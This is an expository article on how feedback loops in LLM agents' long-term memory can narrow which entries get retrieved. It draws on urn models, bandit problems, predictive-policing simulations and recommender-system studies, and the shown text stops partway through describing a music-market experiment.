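# Self-reinforcing retrieval loops in agent memory: what research on recommender systems predicts

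## What is a self-reinforcing retrieval loop?

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and on its own it retains nothing between tasks. Many agents therefore have a long-term memory, which is a store of text outside the model that the agent writes to and retrieves from. Each item in the store, called an entry, may be a fact, a record of a past attempt, a summary or a rule. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed, so the agent learns from its tasks only through the store.

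A self-reinforcing retrieval loop forms in such a system when retrieving an entry makes that entry, or a very similar one, more likely to be retrieved again. The agent retrieves an entry and acts on it. The result changes the store, perhaps by raising the entry's score or adding a new entry that repeats its content, and the next retrieval draws on the changed store. After enough rounds, an agent with thousands of entries may in practice use only a dozen of them.

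Recommender systems, the software that picks films, songs or products for people, have a similar cycle. What a service shows affects what people click, and the clicks affect what it shows next. Researchers have studied the resulting concentration on popular items for years. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, reviewed 123 papers, the oldest from 2008. Agent memory is a newer subject. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, count hundreds of papers from 2025 alone. But few researchers have had time to observe how a memory store changes over a long period, so research on recommender systems is a reasonable place to look for predictions.

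### One turn of the memory cycle

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes agent memory as three operations on a changing store. Formation turns the products of a task (tool outputs, reasoning, feedback, the agent's evaluation of itself) into candidate entries. Evolution merges the candidates into the store, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless. Retrieval builds a query from the current task and returns matching content to the model. Some agents retrieve once at the start of a task, while others retrieve at every step.

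MemRL is a convenient system for following one full turn of the loop because each step has an explicit rule. In *MemRL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the system on programming problems, household tasks in a text simulator, operating-system and database tasks, and questions from a very hard exam.

A task arrives as text. An embedding model converts the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Each entry already has a vector; in MemRL it represents the task that the entry came from. Similarity search compares the new vector with the stored ones, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

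cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

The system then keeps the k highest-scoring entries and ignores the rest, which is called top-k retrieval. Usually, k is small. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. For each task, an agent that answers questions from hospital records retrieved four past cases, a network intrusion detector retrieved three, and a driving agent retrieved one.

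MemRL selects in two passes. It collects the most similar entries above a threshold, then re-ranks them by a weighted sum, after putting both quantities on a common scale:

score = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · Q

Q is the entry's learned usefulness, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of usefulness relative to similarity. The retriever puts the few highest-scoring entries into the model's context, the text it reads before acting. Exposure means that an entry has been placed in this context.

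The model acts, and the environment returns a reward r, for instance 1 if a program runs correctly and 0 if it fails. MemRL then revises the usefulness of every exposed entry:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α · (r − Q(old))

With a learning rate α of 0.2, an entry with a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a success and falls to 0.4 after a failure. Entries outside the context keep their values. Finally, a language model summarises the attempt, and the system stores the summary as a new entry with its own starting value. Storing the agent's own output where later searches can find it is called write-back.

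Q in this example is a usage-based score, one that changes with how often, how recently or how successfully the agent used an entry. MemRL computes it from real outcomes. In ordinary deployment there is often no test to run, so the score is a self-grade, meaning that the agent or a closely related model marks the work without a correct answer to check against. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that once such a score influences which entries the agent retrieves or trusts, it acts as a reward, and the agent's behaviour shifts although nobody has retrained the model.

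These agents improve through a closed loop from experience to memory and back, which Huang and colleagues treat as the main reason for giving them a memory. Whether the loop causes problems depends on what it strengthens.

### The recommender's cycle beside it

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the recommender's cycle into three stages. The service collects data on what users do, a model learns their preferences from the data, and the service shows new recommendations. These recommendations affect what users do next, which changes the data for the next round. The parts of this cycle correspond roughly to the parts of an agent as follows.

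| Recommender system | Agent with a memory |
|---|---|
| Catalogue of items | Store of entries |
| Item | Entry |
| User | Model working on a task |
| Short list on the screen | Entries in the model's context |
| Click, purchase or rating | Usefulness score |
| Retraining on new clicks | Score updates and write-back |

The row for the user is debatable. *Agent Memory as Recommendation* (Zhang, 2026) formalizes the comparison by treating the incoming request as the user, the stored conversation turns as the items, and the context as a "slate", a set of items shown together under a length limit. This makes sense when the goal is to fill one context well, since the request determines what is relevant. For studying loops, the model is the better counterpart to the user, because its output depends on the items in its context and comes back as feedback.

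The feedback also differs, because a click applies to one item, while a task result, as Zhang notes, applies to the whole context. MemRL gives the same reward to every entry it exposed, so an unused entry gains as much as a useful one beside it. In tests of several memory systems, *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) found that the agent acted on an average of only 0.40% to 4.08% of the entries it received, and counted 51.3% to 79.7% of the relevant entries as unused. A system that credits entries for being exposed, whether or not they influenced the agent, will misjudge them.

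The term "exposure bias" carries over from the recommender literature with little change. It is the distortion that arises because feedback exists only for items that the system showed. Chen and colleagues explain that when a user has not clicked on an item, either the user dislikes it or the user has never seen it, and the click record looks the same in both cases. MemRL has the same problem. An entry that never reaches the context keeps its starting value, which carries no information about whether the entry would have helped.

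Popularity bias means favouring items that people already use often, beyond what their merit justifies. That last condition is awkward to apply. Klimashevskaia and colleagues give the example of a recommender that shows the best-sellers to everybody, where it is hard to say whether those items get more attention than their popularity warrants. They propose calling this a bias only when the focus on popular items makes the system less valuable or harms someone. For an agent, a natural measure of an entry's merit is how much it helps on the tasks for which the agent retrieves it, but this is rarely known in practice.

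### How the loop closes

One retrieval leads to the next in three separate ways. These often operate together in the same system, but a designer can block one without blocking the others.

Usage can change an entry's score through MemRL's Q or through cruder signals. In *MEMOIR* (2026), an entry that receives credit for an answer gets a new importance weight, and its retrieval count goes up by one. Both numbers affect later rankings. The count is also used to give a bonus to rarely retrieved entries, so tracking usage can reduce concentration as well as increase it. Other systems use the score to decide which entries to keep. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a store that removes the entries with the lowest retention scores when it exceeds its size limit. The score favours entries that are successful, specific and often accessed, and penalises old,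 unused, redundant or failed ones. Unlike an entry that drops in a ranking, a removed entry has no chance of being retrieved again.

An agent can change what it later retrieves by storing its outputs as new entries. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reduces this process to one repeated step, in which the agent retrieves k of the n records in the store, answers, and appends one record. If an agent answers ten tasks from one entry and stores each answer, the store may gain ten entries similar to the original, and a plain similarity search will tend to find them whenever it would have found the original. This process uses no usage-based score, so removing popularity from the ranking formula does not prevent it.

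Retrieved entries can also change the agent's behaviour, which determines what experience it gathers. When the current task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the recorded output, a tendency Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. This is how memory helps when the record is correct, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and write-back may then store it a second time.

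In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), several agents built towers out of blocks and kept their lessons in text files. Agent 7 was among the weakest builders in its group. Its file contained the false belief that the action for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the experimenters erased every mention of this belief, the agent's towers became significantly taller. An agent that follows such a note learns mostly about throwing, so it seldom sees evidence that would correct the note. This loop works through the agent's actions and the evidence they produce, so it can form without a popularity score or duplicate entries in the memory store.

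Each route can also make an entry less likely to be retrieved again. For example, a MemRL entry that keeps failing loses value and drops down the ranking. A loop is self-reinforcing only if the returning signal favours whatever the agent just retrieved, either because the entry helped or because the signal is inaccurate.

### What becomes narrower

"Narrowing" can mean a loss of variety in which entries the agent uses, in what the store contains, or in what the agent does. One of these can narrow without the others, but people tend to switch between these meanings because they assume all three narrow together.

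If a store holds a thousand distinct lessons but the retriever only ever picks a dozen, use has narrowed while the contents are as varied as before. Changing the ranking rule could bring the other lessons back into use. If a store instead holds a hundred paraphrases of one lesson, all retrieved equally often, any count of use looks perfectly balanced even though the contents have collapsed. Changing the ranking rule can't fix this, because the store has no other lessons to retrieve.

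Behaviour can diverge from both. Since models act on only a small share of what they receive, an agent may retrieve the same few entries all day and still solve its tasks in varied ways, using general knowledge in its weights. Behaviour can also be narrow when retrieval is varied, because many different entries can contain the same advice. Agent 7's throwing habit is narrowed behaviour that retrieval counts would not have revealed.

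### Ten entries

Uneven use is the easiest of the three to measure. Suppose an agent has ten entries in memory and has made 100 retrievals, each returning one entry. The entries were retrieved 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, compares every entry with every other. Write xᵢ for the count of entry i, n for the number of entries and x̄ for the mean count:

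G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 n² x̄)

The differences add up to 1,244 and the mean count is 10, so G = 1,244 / 2,000, or about 0.62. If every entry were retrieved equally often, G would be 0. If one entry received all hundred retrievals, G would be 0.9, the maximum for ten entries. This maximum approaches 1 as the store grows.

The effective number of entries starts from shares instead. If pᵢ is the fraction of all retrievals that went to entry i, then

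N = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

The squared shares sum to 0.3074, of which the top entry contributes 0.25, so N is about 3.3. Retrievals are as concentrated as if the agent had divided them equally among 3.3 entries. Ecologists count species in the same way, so a forest with one dominant tree species and nine rare ones has an effective count well below ten.

Adding ten entries that the agent has never retrieved raises the Gini coefficient from 0.62 to 0.81 but leaves the effective number at 3.3. Two Gini coefficients are therefore comparable only if both include never-retrieved entries or both exclude them.

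The example is realistic. Its most-used 10% of memories, a single entry, accounts for half of all use. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of memory in systems of cooperating agents, the most-used 10% received between 21.1% and 62.0% of all exposures, depending on the setting.

We can't tell from the counts alone whether that is too much. Suppose the top entry records the date on which a company's financial year ends, and half of the hundred tasks depend on that date. Then fifty retrievals are right, and a rule that forced equal use would make the agent worse. Klimashevskaia and colleagues call the recommender equivalent "natural bias". Some products are better or cheaper and some songs appeal to more people, so nobody should expect a flat distribution. Feng, Ding and Fan (2026), in *The Retriever Should Remember*, expect the same of agents' stores, where some memories are relevant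 to several different information needs. They also warn that similarity is only a stand-in for relevance, because an entry can share a query's vocabulary without adding anything to the answer, and the missing fact may be in an entry that looks unrelated.

But popularity bias could also have produced the same ten counts. The top entry might have been in the context when an early task went well, received a higher score, and then been retrieved in place of an entry that now has three uses but would have served thirty of those fifty tasks better.

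A high Gini coefficient also doesn't show that a feedback loop produced it. In a control experiment in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) simulated a walker that moved at random through networks of states, with no language model choosing its steps. Access to the stored states had Gini coefficients of 0.44 to 0.63 with top-k retrieval on, and still 0.29 to 0.35 with it off. The ten-entry example's coefficient of 0.62 is within the range the random walker produced with retrieval on.

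Whether a memory deserves to be used often also depends on what the memory is for. Generative Agents, a simulation from 2023, ranked memories partly by how recently the agent had accessed them, which favoured memories already in use. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025), a paper on agents that run mobile networks, uses this case to distinguish retrieving what is useful from retrieving a representative sample of the past. An agent that mostly recalls its successes may do well on the next task but still badly misjudge how often its methods fail.

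Judging whether an entry deserved its count of fifty requires knowing how the other nine entries would have performed on the same tasks. The agent's log lacks those results because it records outcomes only for entries that the retriever returned.

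## Why can an early lead become permanent?

The outcomes missing from an agent's log would do little harm if every neglected entry eventually got another chance, but that depends on how much past use increases the probability of future use. Some simple mathematical models give exact answers, and in several of them an entry can keep its lead forever even if it is no better than its rivals, or is worse.

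### Drawing balls from an urn

An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. George Pólya used this urn to model processes such as the spread of infectious disease. In a retrieval loop, each colour represents a memory entry and each added ball represents one past use. The agent's chance of using an entry is proportional to the number of balls of its colour, so each use makes another more likely.

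Red's share always settles, but at a different value in each run. Three draws show why. The order red, red, black has probability 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/12. The order red, black, red has probability 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4 = 1/12, and black, red, red also has probability 1/12. Two reds in three draws therefore have probability 3/12, or 1/4, and the same arithmetic gives 1/4 for no reds, one red and three reds. After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1).

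In the long run, red's share has a uniform distribution, so it is as likely to end between 90% and 100% as between 45% and 55%. One colour ends with more than 90% of the urn in a fifth of runs, a tenth for each colour, although nothing distinguishes the two colours. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, notes that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this effect, and that economists call it "lock-in".

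Chance has the most effect early on. The first draw moves red's share from one half to either a third or two thirds, while the thousandth hardly changes it. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour instead, the final share usually falls between 39% and 61%, and one colour ends above 90% in fewer than one run in 100,000.

The final shares are still unequal with more colours. With ten colours, starting with one ball of each, the largest final share averages 29% and the Gini coefficient averages 0.45. Reinforcement alone could therefore lead an agent to use ten equally useful entries quite unequally.

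A variant by Bernard Friedman also adds a few balls of the colour that was not drawn. Any such addition, however small, eventually brings the shares to one half each, even in Pemantle's example, where each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. But this can take a very long time. At 1,000 to one, halving an early lead takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many draws as have already been made, and at nine to one it takes 32 times as many.

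### When the chance grows faster than use

Pólya's urn sits exactly on a boundary. Suppose that the chance of drawing colour i is proportional to

F(k) = mᵢ · k^β

where k is the number of balls of that colour, mᵢ is the colour's merit and the exponent β sets the strength of the reinforcement. Pólya's urn has β = 1 and equal merits. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe the long-run behaviour for this and many other forms of F. One of their examples, from the economist Brian Arthur, is a car market in which every electric car sold brings more charging stations and makes the next sale easier.

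Suppose two equally good entries have 20 and 10 uses, and each one's chance of getting the next use is proportional to its past uses raised to an exponent. The leader has 67% of all uses. With an exponent of 0.5, its chance of getting the next use is 59%, so its share tends to fall. With an exponent of 1, the chance is 67%, and its share stays the same on average. With an exponent of 2, the chance is 80%, so its share tends to grow.

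| Exponent | Entries of equal merit | One entry slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Shares become equal, whatever the start | Shares settle at fixed values, higher for the better entry |
| Exactly 1 | Shares settle at random values | The better entry's share tends to 100% |
| Above 1 | One entry takes every draw after some point, and luck decides which | One entry takes every draw after some point, and it may be the worse one |

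Giving each entry its own timer shows where the boundary comes from. After an entry has been used k times, the wait before its next use is random, with an average of 1/F(k). Listing all the entries' uses in time order reproduces the urn exactly. At exponent 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so every entry keeps collecting uses forever. At exponent 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum is about 1.64, so an entry can collect infinitely many uses in a finite time. When the first entry does so, the others stay at the counts they have reached.

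One entry can take over almost immediately. With an exponent of 2 and two entries that start with a count of one each, the first draw raises one entry's count to two, which gives it a 4/5 chance of winning the next draw. If it keeps winning, its chance rises to 9/10, then 16/17, and so on. The product of all these chances is 0.54, so in more than half of runs the entry that wins the first draw wins every later one too. Oliveira (2018) proves in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that, for exponents above 1, an entry that holds a majority when the urn is already large will very probably never fall much below that share.

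Some scoring rules reinforce more strongly than any power of the use count. If a system picks entries with probability proportional to e^score, and each use adds a fixed amount to the score, an entry's weight in the draw grows exponentially with use. For example, if three equally good entries have 6, 4 and 4 uses, and each use adds 1 to the score, the entry with 6 uses takes every later draw in about 68% of runs. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that under exponential reinforcement, once the counts are large, merit hardly affects which entry wins. A bonus proportional to the logarithm of the count reinforces much less strongly, because the weight then grows only as a power of the count.

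Even weak reinforcement, with an exponent below 1, exaggerates differences in merit, although merit still decides the final shares. If two entries have merits of 0.7 and 0.5, the better one gets 66% of draws with an exponent of 0.5 and 97% with an exponent of 0.9. Equal entries approach equal shares very slowly when the exponent is close to 1. At 0.9, the number of draws must grow about a thousandfold to halve the leader's excess share. A system that shows only the top of a ranking has a further problem, because for any exponent above one half the lead changes only finitely many times. One entry ends up permanently in first place, even as its share falls back towards the average.

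The boundary remains even when new items keep arriving. *On a Preferential Attachment and Generalized Pólya's Urn Model* (Collevecchio, Cotar and LiCalzi, 2013) describes a model in which new groups keep appearing, each with one member, while other newcomers join existing groups with probability proportional to a function of group size. When that function is a power of group size with an exponent above 1, exactly one group grows without limit, and only finitely many groups ever gain a second member. If a memory store behaved the same way, it would keep growing, but almost everything the agent wrote after some date would go unused.

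All these urn models make strong assumptions: an entry's chance of being chosen depends only on the counts and a fixed merit, every entry competes for every task, and nobody deletes or forgets anything. According to *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023), real markets seldom have a monopoly as complete as the model's, and often have more than one very large player.

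### Counting only what a patrol finds

In the urns so far, drawing a colour always makes it more likely to be drawn again. A score based on results should be safer, since an entry would have to succeed before its score rose. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines this kind of rule in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police.

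In the simplest version of the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. Each morning the officer draws a coloured ball from an urn to choose which area to patrol. If the officer finds a crime there, a ball of that area's colour is added to the urn. Otherwise the urn stays the same. The model generously assumes that the officer finds crime at each area's true rate, that the record contains only counts, and that an area without a patrol adds nothing to the record. The goal is to send police to each area in proportion to its crime.

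When both areas have the same crime rate, this is a slowed-down Pólya urn. The long-run estimate for each area is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the balls present at the start, so the two estimates do not converge to the same value.

With unequal rates the result is worse. Suppose crime turns up on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair division would send the officer to A on 48% of days. But the chance that the next added ball is A's equals

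n_A · 0.10 / (n_A · 0.10 + n_B · 0.11)

where n_A and n_B are the current numbers of balls. This is an urn with exponent 1 and slightly unequal merits, so B's share tends to 100% with certainty. The system picks the right winner and gives it far too much.

Here too, the takeover is certain eventually but can be very slow. At rates this close, B's recorded crimes must grow about 2,000-fold to halve A's ratio to B, which would take longer than any police force will last. The takeover is faster when the rates differ more or when older records are forgotten. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated drug-use rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Proportional policing would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first area. The simulated system moved towards sending all of them there within 1,000 days.

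Crimes reported by residents are a partial remedy, because they enter the record whether or not an officer was present. If reported crimes and those discovered by patrols have equal weight, A's share of patrols in the 10% and 11% example settles at 46%, close to the correct 48%. With rates of 10% and 30%, A gets 18% of patrols when it should get 25%. Outside evidence such as these reports therefore reduces a complete takeover to a moderate distortion, at least if residents report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

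Their full remedy is to discard observations from each place in proportion to how often the officer goes there. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days and B on the other 10%, the system discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. Frequent visits then no longer inflate the record, and the urn settles at the true ratio. Statisticians get the same effect by weighting each observation by one over the probability of making it. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, filtering the input this way brought the predictions close to the correct ratio without changing the program.

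This correction needs some chance of visiting each area. When a rule stops visiting an area altogether, there are no observations left to reweight.

### One unlucky trial

Most retrievers return only the top-ranked entries, so an entry's chance of exposure can fall to zero. Mathematicians study such choices as multi-armed bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and sees only the result of the option chosen. The greedy rule is to pick the option with the best average so far.

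Suppose an agent has two entries for the same kind of task. One leads to success 70% of the time and the other 50%, but the agent doesn't know this. It tries each once, then always uses the one with the higher average success rate. The better entry fails its first try with probability 0.3 and the worse one succeeds with probability 0.5, so both happen with probability 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15. In that case, the better entry has an average of 0 and the worse one an average of 1. The worse entry will go on to fail about half the time, but its one success keeps its average above 0, so the agent never tries the better entry again. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, call this a classic example of how greedy choice fails.

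The total risk is higher than 15%, because both entries fail their first trial in another 15% of cases. If the agent breaks ties at random, the first entry to succeed after that keeps its place for good, and this is the worse one with probability 5/12. That brings the risk to 21%. The agent can also settle on the worse entry when both succeed at first and the better one then has a bad run. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) proves that greedy choice always settles on one option in the end. This is the option whose running average has the highest low point, so a single bad stretch can matter more than the long-run success rate.

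The early lead becomes permanent in this example only because each entry's score is an average over its whole history. Under MemRL's update rule, older successes count for less over time. The unlucky first trials would leave the better entry at 0.4 and the worse one at 0.6. Two failures in a row would then lower the worse entry to 0.384, below the better entry's 0.4, so the better entry would be tried again.

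More initial trials reduce the risk of locking in the worse entry less than one might expect. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, each entry needs about a dozen trials before the typical error in the measured difference falls to the size of the true difference. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise to prove that, when there are too few trials to tell two options apart, the chance of never retrying the better one is at least proportional to the gap between their success rates. Considering only the case where the better option fails every initial trial badly understates this chance, because the probability of that case shrinks exponentially with the number of trials.

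An early lead can become permanent even if users experiment a little for their own benefit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a series of people who each make a few choices, see everything their predecessors tried, and do what is best for themselves. One of its examples is people who share strategies for prompting an AI. Each person has a reason to try something new early on, since it may improve their later choices. But with two options, success-or-failure results and a small penalty per try, there is a nonzero chance that the group abandons the better option, for any fixed number of choices per person.

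Greedy choice does work in some settings. Slivkins and colleagues show that, for any finite set of possibilities, its success depends on whether the agent can tell that an option is poor from the results of choosing it. If the agent knows that two entries' success rates add up to 1.2, and sees one succeed half the time, it can infer that the other succeeds 70% of the time. Without such knowledge, there may be a "decoy", an alternative account of the world that fits every result the agent keeps seeing and in which its current choice is the best. The agent can then repeat that choice forever without seeing evidence against it. Varied tasks can help, because different options may look best for different tasks, but the proofs that greedy choice succeeds also require results to follow a simple pattern shared across tasks.

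An early lead also does less harm when there are many good options. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that always choosing the option that currently ranks best performs close to optimally when there are very many options. Options that disappoint are dropped and others get tried, so exploration happens without deliberately choosing lower-ranked options to learn their value. Use may still narrow to a single entry, but the success rate is high because that entry is a good one.

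How much exploration is worthwhile also depends on the number of tasks. In the two-entry example, a 15% risk of losing 0.2 successes per task means an expected loss of 0.6 successes over 20 tasks. Each deliberate trial of the worse entry loses 0.2 successes on average, so avoiding the risk justifies only three such trials. Over 10,000 tasks, the expected loss is 300 successes, which would justify 1,500 trials. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues defend a modified greedy rule for short horizons, which starts every option with some imaginary successes. If each entry begins with five successes in five imaginary trials, the better entry's score after its failure is 5/6 instead of 0, and the worse entry soon drops below that. In their analysis, the risk of a permanent mistake falls exponentially as the number of imaginary trials grows, while the loss from extra real trials rises only in proportion.

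### When exposure changes the user

In these bandit models, each entry has a fixed merit that the agent may fail to discover. In a recommender, however, what users see can change their tastes. Someone who keeps seeing cooking videos may come to like them more, and then their clicks accurately reflect a taste that the system helped to produce.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in item a at time t by a number μₜ(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. At each step the system shows a few items, the user clicks on some of them, and the user's interest in each item shown changes. In the paper's simulations, the user clicks on a shown item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click raises the user's interest in the item by a small step δ(a), and showing the item without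 a click lowers it by the same amount.

With a positive step, this creates a tipping point at zero. When μ is 0, the user clicks half the time, and the increases and decreases in interest cancel on average. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. At μ = −1 interest tends to fall, and further clicks become less likely.

Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They measure the distance over all items:

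‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² )

Degeneracy is weak if this distance eventually exceeds any given bound, even if it later shrinks again. It is strong if the distance tends to infinity. The paper proves each kind for an item that the system shows infinitely often, assuming that random influences are independent from one step to the next.

Weak degeneracy requires only a technical continuity condition and that interest always has some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level, and of falling further when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that single steps have a maximum size and that, far from the middle, interest moves outwards on average by at least some fixed amount. The click model above meets this last condition only when δ(a) is positive. The simulations also include items with negative steps, where a click lowers interest and so pulls it back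 towards zero. Jiang and colleagues count these items as diverging too, but their theorem doesn't cover them.

The analysis also assumes that items are independent. Showing a cooking video changes the user's interest only in that video, unless the model treats all cooking videos as a single item. The model also has only one user, so it leaves out how users influence each other's tastes. Jiang and colleagues name the independence of items and users as a main limitation, along with the inability to observe interest directly.

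A more accurate model of the user speeds up degeneration rather than preventing it. A hypothetical "oracle" knows the user's interests exactly and always shows the current favourites. Those are the items most likely to get a click, and each click strengthens the user's interest in them. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is the fastest route to degeneracy if the items in which the user's interest grows fastest eventually occupy the top ranks, which they call the surfacing assumption.

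In one comparison, five systems each chose 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 time steps. Degeneration was fastest for an oracle that knew which items had the largest steps, followed by the ordinary oracle, two standard bandit algorithms that explore, and a system that chose at random. In every system except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five. Random choice also led to degeneration, but slowly.

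Exploration slows degeneration only if the system explores enough. Adding a little noise to the oracle's ranking sped degeneration up. Without noise, the oracle kept showing the items that the user happened to like at the start. With a little noise, it found items in which the user's interest grew faster, and then kept showing those. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration, as expected. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend random exploration that never stops.

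The other remedy is a growing pool of items. If the system shows five items per step and the pool grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average number of exposures per item rises without limit. A cap on exposures can therefore hold forever only if the pool grows at least in proportion to time. In simulations over 10,000 steps, random choice and one of the bandit algorithms, which always shows unseen items first, largely stopped degenerating even with slower growth. The other bandit algorithm needed growth in proportion to time. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate, because nothing in their selection rules made them keep showing the new items.

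## How much narrowing have recommender systems shown?

Urn and bandit models leave out much of what happens on a real service, where many people with different tastes choose among items that keep arriving, and the operator keeps retraining the model. Researchers have added these features to simulations and tested part of the loop on thousands of people.

### Simulated communities

The clicks a recommender learns from depend on both what users like and what the system showed them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a system that trains on such data repeatedly. Each simulated community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive at every step. Each user picks one item per step and never picks the same item twice.

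A user's choice depends on how good an item looks and on its position in the list. The simulation multiplies the item's visible value by n^−0.8, where n is the position. This factor is 1 for the first item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth, so a user takes the tenth item over the first only if it looks more than six times as good.

Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders. One ranks items by overall popularity, one matches items' attributes to the user's profile (content filtering), one uses the choices of the user's friends (social filtering), and one infers hidden dimensions of taste from all users' choices (matrix factorization). They also included a random ranking and an "ideal" recommender that is given each item's true value to each user.

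People with similar tastes should end up choosing similar things, so Chaney and colleagues used the ideal recommender as a baseline. They paired each user with the user whom the system rated most similar and computed the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. They then subtracted the index that the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations, so a result above zero means that the pair's choices overlap more than their tastes justify.

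When the system trained only once, halfway through 100 steps, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When it retrained at every step from the eleventh onwards, all four ordinary recommenders pushed overlap above the ideal level, and overlap kept growing with further retraining. Users did not get a matching gain in value from their choices. Among randomly paired users, the popularity ranking homogenised behaviour most and content filtering least.

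Users who got less value from their choices also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. This is only a correlation, and unusual tastes could explain both. A model that summarises people in a few dimensions describes users with unusual tastes badly and recommends them items that the majority likes.

The simulation can't produce the monopolies seen in the urn models, because no user picks the same item twice. An item can therefore receive at most 100 of the users' 10,000 choices, or 1%.

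Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description, without the original code, and ran each recommender 400 times instead of ten. Their numbers did not match the original's exactly, but they also found much more homogenisation under repeated training. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the original result. The replication uses the same assumptions about how users behave, so it can't test them.

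Other simulations start from records of real behaviour. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) used film ratings from the research website MovieLens. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) cites this work as evidence that repeated retraining can favour popular items and increasingly skew what users choose. Chen and colleagues also report that in several simulations, popular items became more popular and unpopular ones less so.

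Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran eight personalised algorithms for 50 rounds on four datasets of films, music and consumer products. In each round, the system retrains and shows every simulated user 30 items. The user picks one at random and usually rates it highly. Because these users have no tastes of their own, any narrowing comes from the algorithms and the initial data.

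Nearly every algorithm made the distribution of use more unequal over time. NeuMF, a neural model, made it more equal on the smallest dataset. RP3β, a graph-based method, increased diversity on two other datasets at first, then began to reduce it.

The changes were moderate on the film data. The Gini coefficients of all the algorithms stayed roughly between 0.64 and 0.72 on the larger MovieLens dataset, but ranged from about 0.70 to 0.85 on Epinions, a sparser set of product ratings. One likely reason for the difference is that the loop produced a larger share of the Epinions data. Fifty rounds added about 297,000 ratings to the original 572,000 in the film data, making up a third of the final total. On Epinions, they added 424,000 to the original 300,000, or nearly three fifths of the total.

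Accuracy scores are a poor guide to this problem. Holzleitner and colleagues tested each algorithm on a random fifth of the growing data, which includes ratings that the loop produced, so an algorithm can score well by predicting its own earlier recommendations. Chaney and colleagues warn of a similar effect in research generally. MovieLens recommends films by collaborative filtering, which infers tastes from the choices of many users, so similar methods will probably score better than they should when tested on its data.

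### The same songs in eight worlds

Unlike a simulation, a real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song would become a hit again. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006) put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and ran eight separate copies of the market, called worlds.

The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. A randomly chosen fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split evenly among the worlds, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192 people, the songs in each world appeared in a single column,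 with the most downloaded first.

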